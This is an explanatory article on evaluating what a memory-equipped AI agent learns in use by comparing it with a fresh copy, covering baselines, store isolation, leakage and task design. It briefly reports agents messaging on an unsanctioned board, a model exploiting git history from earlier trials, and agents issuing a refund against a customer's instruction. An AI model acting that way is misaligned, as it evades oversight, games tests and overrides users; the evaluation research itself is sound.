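# Comparing a fresh AI agent with one that has accumulated memory, to measure what it learned in use

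## What a learning agent keeps, and why it is compared with a fresh copy

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, such as reading a file, running a command and choosing what to do next based on the result. A language model by itself remembers nothing between sessions. Many agents now save notes, past examples and pieces of code, so an agent may do better work in its third month than on its first day even though nobody has retrained the model. Researchers measure that improvement by running the same tasks twice, once with the agent and everything it has saved, and once with a fresh copy that has no record of earlier work.

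### The parts of an agent that has been at work for three months

Suppose a coding agent has worked for three months in one company's repository, the folder that holds a software project's code and its history. The language model that drives the agent is the *base model*. Training determined the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and three months of fixing bugs has not changed them. The *scaffold* is the program around the model: the prompts, the tools, the loop that passes each result back to the model, and the code that retrieves old records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "agent harness" and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

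The *memory store* is text that the agent keeps between tasks. In the first week the agent runs the project's tests, they fail, and a developer explains that the tests need a local database. The agent writes this down, and from then on it starts the database before running the tests. The *skill library* holds reusable procedures and code that the agent wrote in earlier tasks, such as a script that fills the database with sample customers.

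One such product in daily use is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its documentation describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions. People write the CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions such as build commands and naming conventions. The agent writes its own "auto memory", where it records the user's role and preferences, corrections it has received, decisions and deadlines it could not work out from the code, and where to look for outside information such as an issue tracker. Each repository has its own memory directory. At the start of a conversation, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them.

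Agents generally store three kinds of information. In Reflexion, an agent keeps notes on why it failed at a task and reads them before trying the same task again. In ExpeL, it carries general insights and worked examples from old tasks to different ones. In Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, it saves code that worked and runs it again later.

In all three cases the stores affect behaviour only through what reaches the model or its tools. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put this in a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

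aₜ ~ π(· | θ, I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

At step t, the agent samples an action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the model's weights θ, the fixed instructions I, the current observation oₜ and the retrieved memory mₜ. The retrieval code selects mₜ from the whole memory store M at each step. An *accumulated instance* runs with the M it has built up in use. A *fresh instance* has the same θ, I and retrieval code, but its M is empty.

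### Why a test before deployment misses this kind of learning

M is empty for every user at launch, so a launch test can only score the fresh instance. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by how long an adaptation lasts. A frozen system treats every query independently. In-context learning builds up within a session and disappears when it ends. Storage-based learning survives in an external store while the weights stay fixed, as with the coding agent. Parameter-based learning changes the system itself, usually its weights, during deployment. Developers usually test a snapshot before release and take the result to describe the system people will later use. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that this assumes the system stays the same after release.

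A tester can't know in advance what to put in the stores, for the same reason that *Synergy* (2026) gives about training: each deployed agent meets a particular user's way of communicating, a project's conventions and a set of collaborators, which no central pipeline can anticipate. Two companies that install the same coding agent on the same day will have rather different agents three months later, so a score measured at launch won't describe either of them.

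There is some disagreement about how much of this depends on changed weights. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that evaluations expire for a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights update as people use it, and it explicitly excludes stored memory. Someone can delete a harmful retrieved document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to treat the two differently when something needs repair, but a weaker reason to trust an old score when only the memory has changed, because stored experience alone can change a score greatly.

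*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much earlier experience can change an agent's performance. The researchers built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail of the interface, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. Agents running on six different models then did the same final tasks under three conditions. Where the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time, which is the result a test at launch would have given for all of these agents. Agents that had already done a similar task on the same version succeeded every time. Agents whose earlier task came from the other version, as if the tool had since changed without notice, succeeded 23% of the time. Each model's weights were the same in all three conditions. In the main experiment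 the earlier task was in the conversation history, but the failure also appeared when the researchers moved the experience into memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts.

### Why the launch score is a poor baseline

Testing the agent again after three months and subtracting its launch score doesn't isolate the effect of its stores, because other things have usually changed too. The provider may have moved the agent to a newer model, engineers may have rewritten the prompts and tools, and the tests may run on different machines.

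Something like this happened with Claude Code in the spring of 2026, when users complained for weeks that its work had got worse. In April, Anthropic traced the complaints to several changes it had made. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the faults were in the harness, not the models. One change, in place for four days, was a prompt instruction meant to make the agent less wordy, which hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, so the agent seemed forgetful. A researcher making a before-and-after comparison over those weeks could easily have blamed the decline on bad notes.

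Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the test suite was too narrow to catch a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes. A fresh instance that runs at the same time as the instance with accumulated memory has the same prompts and bugs, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels their effect. This works only if both instances run under the same conditions. For example, a bug that affects idle sessions will distort the comparison if the instance with accumulated memory resumes an old session and the fresh one starts a new session.

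An agent's score can depend on the hardware it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic's engineers varied only the computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest one, partly because extra RAM let the agent install large software packages that would otherwise have crashed the run. The engineers also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, though they had not measured this formally.

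So the useful baseline is a fresh instance that runs today, on the same machines and the same tasks. Here is the coding agent again, with invented scores:

| Run | Memory store and skill library | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | Empty | 50% |
| Fresh instance, today | Empty | 55% |
| Accumulated instance, today | Three months of work | 62% |

The agent's score has risen by 12 points since launch, from 50% to 62%. A fresh instance now scores 55%, 5 points higher than at launch. It has no stored experience, so its gain must come from something else, such as a better model, better tools or a larger machine. The remaining 7 points are associated with the agent's stored experience.

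12 = (62 − 55) + (55 − 50) = 7 + 5

The fresh instance's score today is needed to separate the effect of the stores from that of the other changes. If it had scored 61%, the stores would account for 1 point of the gain and the other changes for 11. If it had scored 48%, the stores would have added 14 points and the other changes would have taken away 2. The launch score would be 50% and the accumulated score 62% in either case, so those two figures alone can't show how much the stores contributed.

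The 7 points, however, measure what these stores are worth to *today's* agent, and the same notes might have been worth more or less to the model that shipped at launch. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, gave the same memory to five models. The three weaker models, which solved at most 31.3% of the problems unaided, gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points from a memory document. The two strongest solved fewer problems under every memory condition, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Each model was run only once, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the pattern of gains and losses is enough to show that the effect of a memory depends on the model using it and can be negative.

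Chance is the other worry. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. One run of each instance would be weak evidence for a 7-point gain, and even weaker evidence for the 5 points.

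### Mitchell's definition of learning

We can judge whether any of this counts as learning by a standard definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if the experience makes it perform better at tasks in T as measured by P. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) opens with this definition.

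The comparison tests this definition almost word for word. E is the three months of work preserved in the stores, T is the kind of task that comes up in the repository, and P is the share of tasks completed. The fresh instance shows performance without E, and the accumulated instance shows performance with it. If the accumulated instance scores 62% and the fresh one 55%, the result meets the definition, provided the gap persists over repeated runs. The rise from 50% to 62% is not enough by itself, because other things changed besides E.

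A rising score can mislead even when the model and tools stay fixed, because an agent that tries often enough will sometimes get lucky. To account for this, *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, kept nothing between them, and was scored on its best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the restarts 36.1. The 6.9-point gap is learning within a single long task, which is much shorter than three months in a repository, but both cases can be tested by comparing equal effort with and without the experience.

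Mitchell's phrase "class of tasks" also matters, because an agent that looks up an old answer has improved at that task but not necessarily at the class. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights improves from feedback it receives in use, and it meets each task four times. The paper raises the objection that the agent may simply be storing answers, and acknowledges that its design does not measure whether the improvement extends to unseen types of task. Showing improvement at a class of tasks requires testing the agent on held-out tasks, meaning ones that did not contribute to its memory.

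*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It calls an agent with a notebook a "well-organized novice" because every session begins with the same weights and the agent's competence without the notes never changes. Those facts are right, and the fresh instance measures that competence. But Mitchell's definition concerns a program, and the program at work in the repository includes the scaffold and the stores. Anyone deciding what the agent may do unsupervised needs to know what the whole program can do with its notebook.

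### What the difference leaves open

The seven-point difference is a net total, so it could come from the single note about the database, or from forty useful notes minus the harm done by ten bad ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes memory both helping and harming agents in paired runs with and without it. On a graphics task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found after several rounds of work that one promising technique brought little improvement; with its memory erased, it pursued the same technique again. In other cases, memory kept the agent committed to an early misjudgement that a fresh start would have avoided. To learn which memories mattered, a tester has to remove them separately.

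The total also doesn't show whose work produced it. In *DelegateEval*, a proposal for evaluating agents that serve outside clients, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to separate the model's contribution from those of the platform, the owner's materials and additional human help. The same problem arises in the coding example if the clean copy lacks the developers' own instruction files as well as the agent's notes. The agent would then get credit for instructions that people wrote.

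The comparison also can't be used to tell whether the model's weights changed. Both of today's instances run on the same base model, so a change in its weights affects both scores and isn't part of what the stores add. Its effect would be included in the 5 points, along with the effects of new prompts, tools and machines. This matters because an agent can learn outside its stores. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that uses its own experience to modify its parameters, context, tools or architecture. If the provider had trained the model on this agent's three months of work, the fresh copy would already have the benefit, and the 7 points would understate what the agent had learned.

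## How to make a clean copy of a deployed agent

For an assistant that only answers questions, making a clean copy means leaving its stored memory out of the prompt. *ConMem* (2026) tests whether a stored memory improves an assistant's answers by comparing two runs that differ only in whether the model receives that memory. A coding agent that has worked in a repository for three months has left traces in many more places, and the tester has to find them before comparing the agent's score with the clean copy's.

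### List every place where state persists

The list starts with the stores that the agent's designers intended. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) sorts them by form: text in the prompt, records in an index searched by similarity of meaning, databases, and code that the agent can run. One agent may have several of these. Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, says the agents it tests in its Context-Bench V2 benchmark have four kinds of memory: system memory that is always in the prompt, files in a folder tracked with the version-control program git, skills that the agent can load, and message history. If a tester emptied only the folder, the agent would still have its skills and its old conversations.

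The agent's state also includes everything it changed while doing its job. The coding agent has committed code, written comments, opened tickets under its own account and left temporary files on the machine. State can even be stored where nobody intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

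The tester records who wrote each item. The developers' instruction files stay in both copies. The agent's changes to the project are harder to classify. Suppose the agent added a note to the project's README that the tests need a local database. A fresh instance that reads the note starts with something the deployed agent had to learn, so the gap between the two scores shrinks.

Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the tester wants to measure. If the tester wants to know what the memory stores add to work in the current repository, the line belongs in both workspaces, since any newcomer would read it. To measure everything the agent learned in three months, the tester should delete the line from both, since the accumulated instance still has the lesson in its notes. The code has to stay in either case, or the two instances would be working on different software.

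### Copy the agent before changing anything

The tester now pauses the agent, so that no note changes during the copying, and copies everything on the list. All later steps use the copies, which matters with hosted products because some of their ways of clearing a memory are permanent.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store in Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents, as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. Developers can export, import and edit the documents through an API. Every change creates a version that nobody can overwrite, and an audit log shows which agent and session a memory came from, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. These histories also help testers work out when a gain occurred, but Anthropic guarantees most versions for only 30 days, so testers have to export any they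 want to keep longer. The service has no restore command, so to return to an earlier version, a developer retrieves its text and writes it into the store again.

When making a clean copy, it is best not to archive or delete the agent's original memory store. Archiving makes the store permanently read-only and prevents new sessions from using it. Deleting it destroys its memories and versions, according to Anthropic's interface reference. It is safer to leave the original alone, create one new store with the exported documents and another that is empty, and start a separate session with each. Anthropic lets developers attach a store only when a session begins, so they can't swap stores halfway through a run.

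Letta's and Claude Code's memories are easier to copy because much of each is stored in ordinary files. A tester can clone Letta's git folder and return to any earlier commit, and can duplicate or empty Claude Code's memory directory like any other folder. Letta tests models on anonymised memories from its own long-running agents, including an office manager and a coding agent. It runs each scenario with the original memory and with a tidied version without duplication. This is a useful extra comparison if the agent's notes are messy.

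### Keep the model, scaffold and surroundings the same

Both copies need the same version of the base model and the same settings, including how much reasoning the model does before it answers. A provider can change which model runs under a given name, so recording the name isn't enough. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a tool for testing how one component, such as memory, changes an agent's behaviour. TRACE logs both the model identifier the researcher requested and the one the provider returned. It also keeps to a single release of its scaffold, and it can run the conditions in random order so that an unannounced change by the provider is less likely to affect only one condition.

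Changing an agent's harness can affect its score more than three months of notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for one model with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, where it chose which notes to carry forward during a game. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that used the provider's context management, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations.

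Those two scores came from different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, the gap was wider, 54.8% against 99.9%. If a tester kept the deployed agent in its usual product but built the clean copy on a simple home-made loop, they could mistake a difference like this for learning. The hidden reasoning is also part of the agent's state, and the tester can't inspect it, so every test run should start a new conversation with the provider.

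Surroundings other than computing resources matter too. In Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), a developer describes testing whether agents would choose Microsoft's Azure cloud service without being told to. The agent chose Azure, but the tests had run under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path. Folder names such as "test" or "poc" (proof of concept) also led agents to skip authentication and simplify their error handling. A tester may well make the same mistake with a clean copy by putting it in a folder called "clean-test". Both copies should have the same neutral path, operating system and tool versions.

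The tester has to restore this starting point before every run, because each run changes the files that the next one would see. If the tasks have a random element, both instances should get the same draws. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared agents with and without memory using the same five random seeds per task for every memory setting.

### Wipe, withhold, freeze or replace the stores

The two copies are identical so far. The tester now changes the stores, and the meaning of the difference between the scores will depend on which change the tester makes.

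| Design | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping everything | Empties the memory store and skill library in one copy | How much does all the stored experience add? |
| Withholding one store | Blocks the skill library, for example, but leaves the notes readable | How much does this store add to an agent that still has the others? |
| Read-only stores | Lets the agent read its stores but not change them | How well does the agent perform with the stores as they were on the day of the copy? |
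| Filler memory | Replaces the notes with irrelevant text of the same length | Does the gain come from the content of the notes? |

Wiping the memory gives a fresh instance in the strict sense, and the 7-point difference in the coding example was measured this way. Withholding one store at a time can show which store those points came from, and the answer may vary with the kind of work. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) removed an agent's "tool memory" and its "agent memory" in turn. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, the score fell by 8.84 points without the tool memory and 1.61 without the agent memory. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the losses were 0.06 and 6.25 points, respectively.

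Such losses don't have to add up to the loss from wiping everything. Suppose the coding agent has a note about starting the database and also a script that starts it. Blocking either one may have no effect, because the agent can use the other, but blocking both makes the tests fail. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the general point that removing a component shows only what it contributes while the other components are in place.

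The timing of the block also matters. *Reflect After Failure* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical spaces, compared a version with only strategies and a version with only skills. Each version could neither use nor update the missing store, so the agent learned without it from the start. This is a good way to find out whether a design needs both stores. For a deployed agent, the tester would block the finished store only at test time, because an agent that never had a skill library might have written fuller notes instead.

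The clean copy must be blocked from every route to the memory store. Hagar lists four ways a memory can reach the model: the system prompt, a hidden message before the user's request, a memory tool, or files in the workspace. Turning off the memory tool does little if the agent can still open the same files with shell commands.

### Why an irrelevant memory is a useful control

A wiped copy has less knowledge than the original, but it also has a shorter prompt. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents that had to use facts from earlier sessions in tasks such as issuing refunds. On the easiest customer-service tasks, putting full transcripts of earlier sessions into the prompt cost 2.7 times as much per session as having no memory. When a customer-service task needed several facts at once, agents with those transcripts succeeded only 60% of the time, although the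 prompt contained every fact. Du attributes this kind of problem to the model having to spread its attention over more text as memory grows.

Filler memory separates the effect of the content from the effect of carrying extra text. Suppose the coding agent runs once more with its notes replaced by equally long notes about an unrelated subject, and completes 52% of the tasks. With the earlier invented scores of 62% and 55%, the gain splits like this:

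62 − 55 = (62 − 52) + (52 − 55) = 10 − 3

If a clean copy scores 55%, the agent with its notes scores 62%, and a copy with filler in place of the notes scores 52%, then the content of the notes adds 10 points and the extra text takes away 3. The agent might do better with a shorter version of the same notes. If the filler run had scored 60%, 5 of the 7 points gained with the notes would have come from something other than their content. Perhaps the longer prompt made the agent check its work more carefully.

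The split is approximate, because unrelated text may distract a model in ways that relevant text doesn't. Hagar gave agents an irrelevant memory about houseplants before asking them about the 2026 US midterm elections. The memory had no detectable effect across the six models together, but it did affect some individual models. So a tester should run the filler with the same model the deployed agent uses. The choice of filler also matters. ExpeL used randomly chosen examples of past tasks, which, unlike text about houseplants, can still show an agent what a successful attempt looks like.

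Memory also changes the number of steps an agent takes. Filler controls for the steps spent opening notes, but not for the steps that real notes save. Those savings may be much larger, since an agent that remembers the database doesn't have to watch the tests fail first. They are a benefit of experience, so they should stay in the comparison. The tester can give both instances the same step limit and report how many steps each one used.

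Jarmak also recommends comparing the agent with its notes and the agent with none to a third agent, whose notes are replaced with the raw record of the earlier work. If the third agent does as well as the one with notes, past information helps, but the agent gained nothing by condensing it into lessons.

### Decide whether the copies may write

If both instances can save new notes during the test, the fresh instance starts to build its own memory with the first task, and the difference between the scores depends on the order of the tasks. Researchers who want to measure the effect of an existing memory therefore freeze it. *EvoDisco* (2026) lets the agent retrieve from its memory during the final tests but not add to it or reorganise it, and *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise doesn't let test results update the agent's memory.

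If a product's prompt tells the agent to save what it learns, the agent may waste steps trying to write to frozen memory, because Anthropic's read-only setting rejects every attempt. The system prompt also includes an automatic note on whether a store is read-only, so both copies should have this setting to keep their prompts the same. For long tasks that require the agent to take notes, the tester can provide a separate scratch folder and erase it after each task.

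Memory writing can stay on if the tester instead wants to measure how quickly each instance learns from now on. The tester then has to keep the correct answers away from whatever writes the memory. Jarmak warns that a component that writes memory can store the answers if it has access to them, and that freezing the memory afterwards doesn't fix the test.

### How old knowledge gets into the fresh instance

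The workspace is the most obvious route for information to leak from the accumulated instance to the clean copy. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history left by earlier trials. A clean copy of a coding agent can likewise read a solution that the accumulated instance committed. To prevent this, testers can restore the whole folder, including its hidden git data, and remove any branches or commits that contain answers to the test tasks.

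Accounts on outside services also keep changes from earlier sessions. In an early trial by Mishra and Mishra, a simulated customer agreed to a refund in one session and told the agent not to issue it yet. Some agents issued it anyway. When a later session tested whether those agents remembered the amount, the refund was already in the database, so the test counted as a success. Mishra and Mishra changed the scoring so that an agent succeeds only if the required change happens during the session itself. For the coding agent, a tester can create test accounts on the issue tracker and restore their contents before each run.

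Deleting a note doesn't always delete its entry in a retrieval index. The index may contain a copy of the text, which the scaffold keeps pasting into the prompt. So the tester should rebuild the index from the empty store.

Shared stores are harder to control because other agents may write to them during the test. Anthropic lets several agents use one store at the same time, and changes made in one session appear in the others. Each test instance therefore needs its own store, or the fresh one could read the other's notes. Both stores can include a frozen copy of a team's shared reference material. If the deployed agent wrote part of that material, the tester has to use the audit log to find that part and remove it from the fresh agent's copy.

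Files on the tester's own computer can also add knowledge to the agent. Pi, the scaffold on which Hagar built TRACE, normally looks for instruction files and installed skills on the machine where it runs. TRACE turns this search off and gives every run a new temporary workspace.

An empty store can cause the opposite problem and make the fresh instance look worse than it is. Anthropic's system prompt automatically includes a description of each attached store, and the developer can add instructions. The example in the documentation tells the agent to check the store before starting any task, so a fresh instance with the same prompt will keep opening an empty folder. Removing the store would save those steps but would also change the prompt. It is better to keep the text for the main comparison, so that both instances have the same scaffold, and then repeat some tasks without the text to see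 how much the useless searches affect the results. The tester should also read the store's description, because it stays in the prompt after the store is wiped and may contain a lesson that someone added.

### Check that the fresh instance is really fresh

The last step is to test whether the fresh instance has information it shouldn't. Mishra and Mishra designed their tasks to allow this test. A program checked that the facts needed for a test, such as an agreed refund amount, appeared in neither the session's inputs nor the initial database. Agents without memory scored zero on all the tasks that depended on those facts but between 83% and 100% on tasks that needed no memory, so they were working properly and lacked only the information.

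A tester can do something similar with the coding agent by picking a dozen details that exist only in its stores, such as the name of a server that a developer once mentioned in conversation. Only the accumulated instance should be able to produce them. If both instances fail, retrieval is probably broken and the check can't rule out a leak. It also helps to put a random phrase into each store of the accumulated copy and search for it in everything the fresh instance's model received. TRACE records the full text sent to the model at each step, which makes it possible to detect a leak even when the agent reads an old note but doesn't mention it in its answer.

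General advice is harder to test than a server name, because a good model may follow it without any memory. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could apply facts about a user to new tasks, and kept a fact only if the model acted on it in fewer than 20% of attempts with an empty memory. A coding agent's note to "write tests before refactoring" would probably fail that standard, so a fresh instance that writes tests first hasn't necessarily seen the note.

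The accumulated instance needs checking as well, because it may never open its notes. Jarmak describes a task that seemed suitable for measuring a tool's effect, but in a trial run the agent worked for 41 turns without using the tool. If an agent has to open its memory itself and never does, both instances have done the task without memory, and any difference between them on that task is due to chance.

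## Choosing the tasks and computing the gain

The tester now has two copies of the agent that differ only in their stores, and must choose which tasks to give them. The tester could restore the old code and have the coding agent fix the same bugs again. The tester could also use held-out tasks, such as bugs that users reported after the agent's memory was copied. Or the tester could start the agent again with empty stores and give it a *stream*, a series of bugs in a set order, where it can use only what it learned from earlier bugs in the series.

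A gain on repeated bugs is the easiest to get, because the notes may contain the fix. Held-out bugs come closer to measuring how much the last three months will help the agent next month, which is what the company wants to know. A stream shows how quickly the gain builds up, but its average includes bugs from early on, when the stores were almost empty. If the agent's advantage over a fresh instance grew steadily from 0 to 14 points, the average gain over the stream would be 7 points, half the final advantage.

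### How repeated tasks reward stored answers

In *Learning on the Job*, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the same 97 tasks four times, with and without a memory of the feedback it had received. In the first round, when the memory was still empty, the agent with memory solved 26 tasks and the agent without it solved 22. By the fourth round, the agent with memory solved 48, while the other agent's results stayed about the same. The agent without memory failed 57 tasks in all four rounds, and the agent with memory solved 28 of those. This gain would be valuable in a job where the same requests recur, even if the agent has only stored the answers.

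An old answer can help even when the new problem is different. *AhaBench* (2026) tested models on problems with no help, then with only the answer to a related problem, and then with a fully worked procedure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 56.5% with no help, 73.9% with the related answer and 95.7% with the procedure. For Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the scores were 15%, 25% and 85%. Doubao's improvement came mostly from the procedure, while GPT-5.4 got almost half of its improvement from the answer alone. If the coding agent is retested on a bug it has already fixed, its notes may hold both the answer and the procedure, and you can't tell from the score which one it used.

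*CLIN*, an early agent with a written memory, shows how much the task set can matter. In ScienceWorld, a text-based world of science experiments, CLIN beat Reflexion by 23 points when it repeated the same task in the same environment. What it had already learned raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in a new environment and by 13 points on a new task. The 23 points are a lead over a different agent, so they can't be compared directly with the other two figures, but anyone who read only that result would expect too much from CLIN in a new environment.

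### The same experience in three tests

*Metis* (2026) measures this difference using the same agent and the same earlier work. The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine applications in which an agent carries out a user's requests. GPT-4o did the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the records of its work into memory. One version of the memory held written notes, and the other held code tools that the agent could call.

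In the in-sample test, the researchers built the memory from all 90 tasks and then ran the same 90 tasks again. In the streaming test, the agent had only memory from earlier tasks in the series.

| Memory | In-sample | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Written notes | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Code tools | 75.6% | 53.3% |

Compared with having no memory, the notes raised the agent's score by 15.6 points in-sample and 10 points in the stream. The tools raised it by 12.3 points in-sample but lowered it by 10 points in the stream, where the tasks were new. A tester who had run only the in-sample test would have thought both kinds of memory were worth having.

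*Metis* attributes this to how the agent uses notes and tools. The agent reads a note as advice and can ignore it if it doesn't fit. It sees only a short description of a tool, so a tool made from a run that went wrong repeats the same mistake every time the agent calls it. *Metis* also reports that the agent often trusted a tool's result without checking it, even when the result was empty or wrong.

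The 22.3-point fall for code probably overstates the problem a little. The researchers removed one broken tool by hand before the in-sample test, but not in the stream. Each task is also worth 1.1 points, so a 10-point loss means nine more failures. And the tools came from a deliberately simple method that wrote code after single tasks. The finished Metis system turns a plan into a tool only after the agent has selected it repeatedly, and the tool must then pass technical checks. A version of Metis with only code memory, which had the checks but did not wait for repeated use, beat the agent without memory by 4.1 points on a separate set of tasks.

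The researchers then froze the finished system's memory and tested the system on held-out tasks, which they chose in two ways. AppWorld's official split puts all variants of a scenario in the same set, and its test tasks combine several applications more often than its training tasks do. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and drew new training and test sets at random, so variants of one scenario could appear in both.

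On the random split, the agent scored 54.8% without memory, 66.1% with Metis and 65.5% with a rival system called SkillX. On the official split, where the test tasks were less like the earlier ones, it scored 51.8% without memory, 60.1% with Metis and 54.8% with SkillX. SkillX's gain fell from 10.7 points on the random split to 3.0 on the official one, while Metis's fell from 11.3 to 8.3.

The gains differed even though both tests used held-out tasks, so a tester has to say how close the new tasks are to the old ones. A new bug in a module that the coding agent repaired last week is a much easier test of its memory than a bug in a part of the project it has never opened. *Metis* leaves out another AppWorld test because its applications never appear in training, so no relevant experience could exist. That makes sense for measuring reuse, but a company's agent will meet such tasks, and its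 old notes could make it perform worse on them.

### Streams with and without something to reuse

If an agent shows no gain over a stream of tasks, its memory may be poor or the stream may have contained nothing worth remembering. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by building two kinds of stream for coding, research and language reasoning tasks. The first kind is built so that part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier task will be useful later. The second is an ordinary series of tasks without that guarantee.

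For the coding agent, a stream of tasks built for reuse might start with a bug in the code that reads dates and later include a report that prints the wrong month for the same reason. An agent that kept a good note about the first bug should fix the second sooner. If it doesn't, its memory has failed, because the stream included a chance to use it.

Shu and colleagues found it hard to tell good memory designs from bad ones on ordinary streams, and easier on streams built for reuse. On ordinary streams and held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. I expect a company's real work to look more like an ordinary stream, so I would read a high gain on a stream built for reuse as showing what the agent can learn under good conditions.

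*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* adds that a stream can show how the agent reorganised and forgot things along the way, which a test of the finished memory does not.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six long streams in which each problem can teach the agent something about the next. They use the word "task" for a whole stream and "instance" for a single problem in it. A stream has to meet three criteria before they admit it:

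- **Headroom.** Any agent should start well below the maximum score. What it needs to learn must be specific to the stream, so that a model can't already know it from training.
- **Shared latent structure.** The problems must have something in common that nobody tells the agent, such as the layout of a database or the habits of an opponent.
- **A learning mechanism.** Earlier problems must produce information that helps with later ones, for example error messages or failed tests.

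These criteria rule out putting an existing benchmark's problems in a row, because benchmark designers usually choose problems that are as different as possible. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the work was realistic, that knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and that the improvement would be large enough to measure.

| Stream | Problems | What the agent can learn | Reward |
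|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and true channels |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 bugs from two Python projects | Where the code and tests are | Steps saved on solved bugs |
| Cohort studies | 20 datasets on a fictional disease | Which factors affect survival | Improvement over a simple average |
| Database exploration | 40 questions | How the database stores its data | Queries saved on correct answers |
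| Poker | 120 hands | How each opponent plays | Profit |
| Sales prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | How prices, products and places affect demand | Accuracy of the forecast |

In the database stream, the agent answers questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. The researchers gave the tables and columns obscure names. For example, the Electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", and a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while the other two product groups use dollars. An agent that doesn't know this will get the wrong answer when it compares prices.

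A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed queries that the agent used. Suppose the question is how many verified purchases there were in Electronics. An agent that remembers the two names needs one query and scores 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. An agent that has to find them again might need three and score 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. A wrong answer scores 0, so memory raises the score much more by preventing a mistake than by saving a query or two.

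After question 20 the database changes. A new column holds the current Electronics prices, but the old column is still there, so an agent that relies on its notes will get a wrong answer and no error message. The date column for musical instruments splits into year and month, and some of the old dates disappear. The second half therefore tests whether the agent can stop using notes that were correct in the first half.

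One of the six streams, the 19 bugs, may not fully meet the headroom criterion. The bugs come from two public projects, tablib and tenacity, whose code a model may have seen in training. A fresh instance would then already know some of what the agent is supposed to learn, and the gain would be smaller. A private repository like the one in the coding example doesn't have this problem.

### Gain and normalised gain

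Asawa and colleagues call the run that keeps its experience from one problem to the next *stateful*, and the run that starts fresh each time *stateless*. The gain on problem t is the difference between the two rewards:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

Subtracting the stateless run's reward from the stateful run's reward on the same problem removes the effect of the problem's difficulty. Let bₜ be the reward that a fresh instance gets on problem t, which is low for hard problems and high for easy ones, and let mₜ be the amount that memory adds or takes away. The stateful run gets bₜ + mₜ and the stateless run gets bₜ, so their difference is mₜ. A rising score in the stateful run alone could mean only that the later problems were easier. The subtraction doesn't remove the effects of chance on the two runs.

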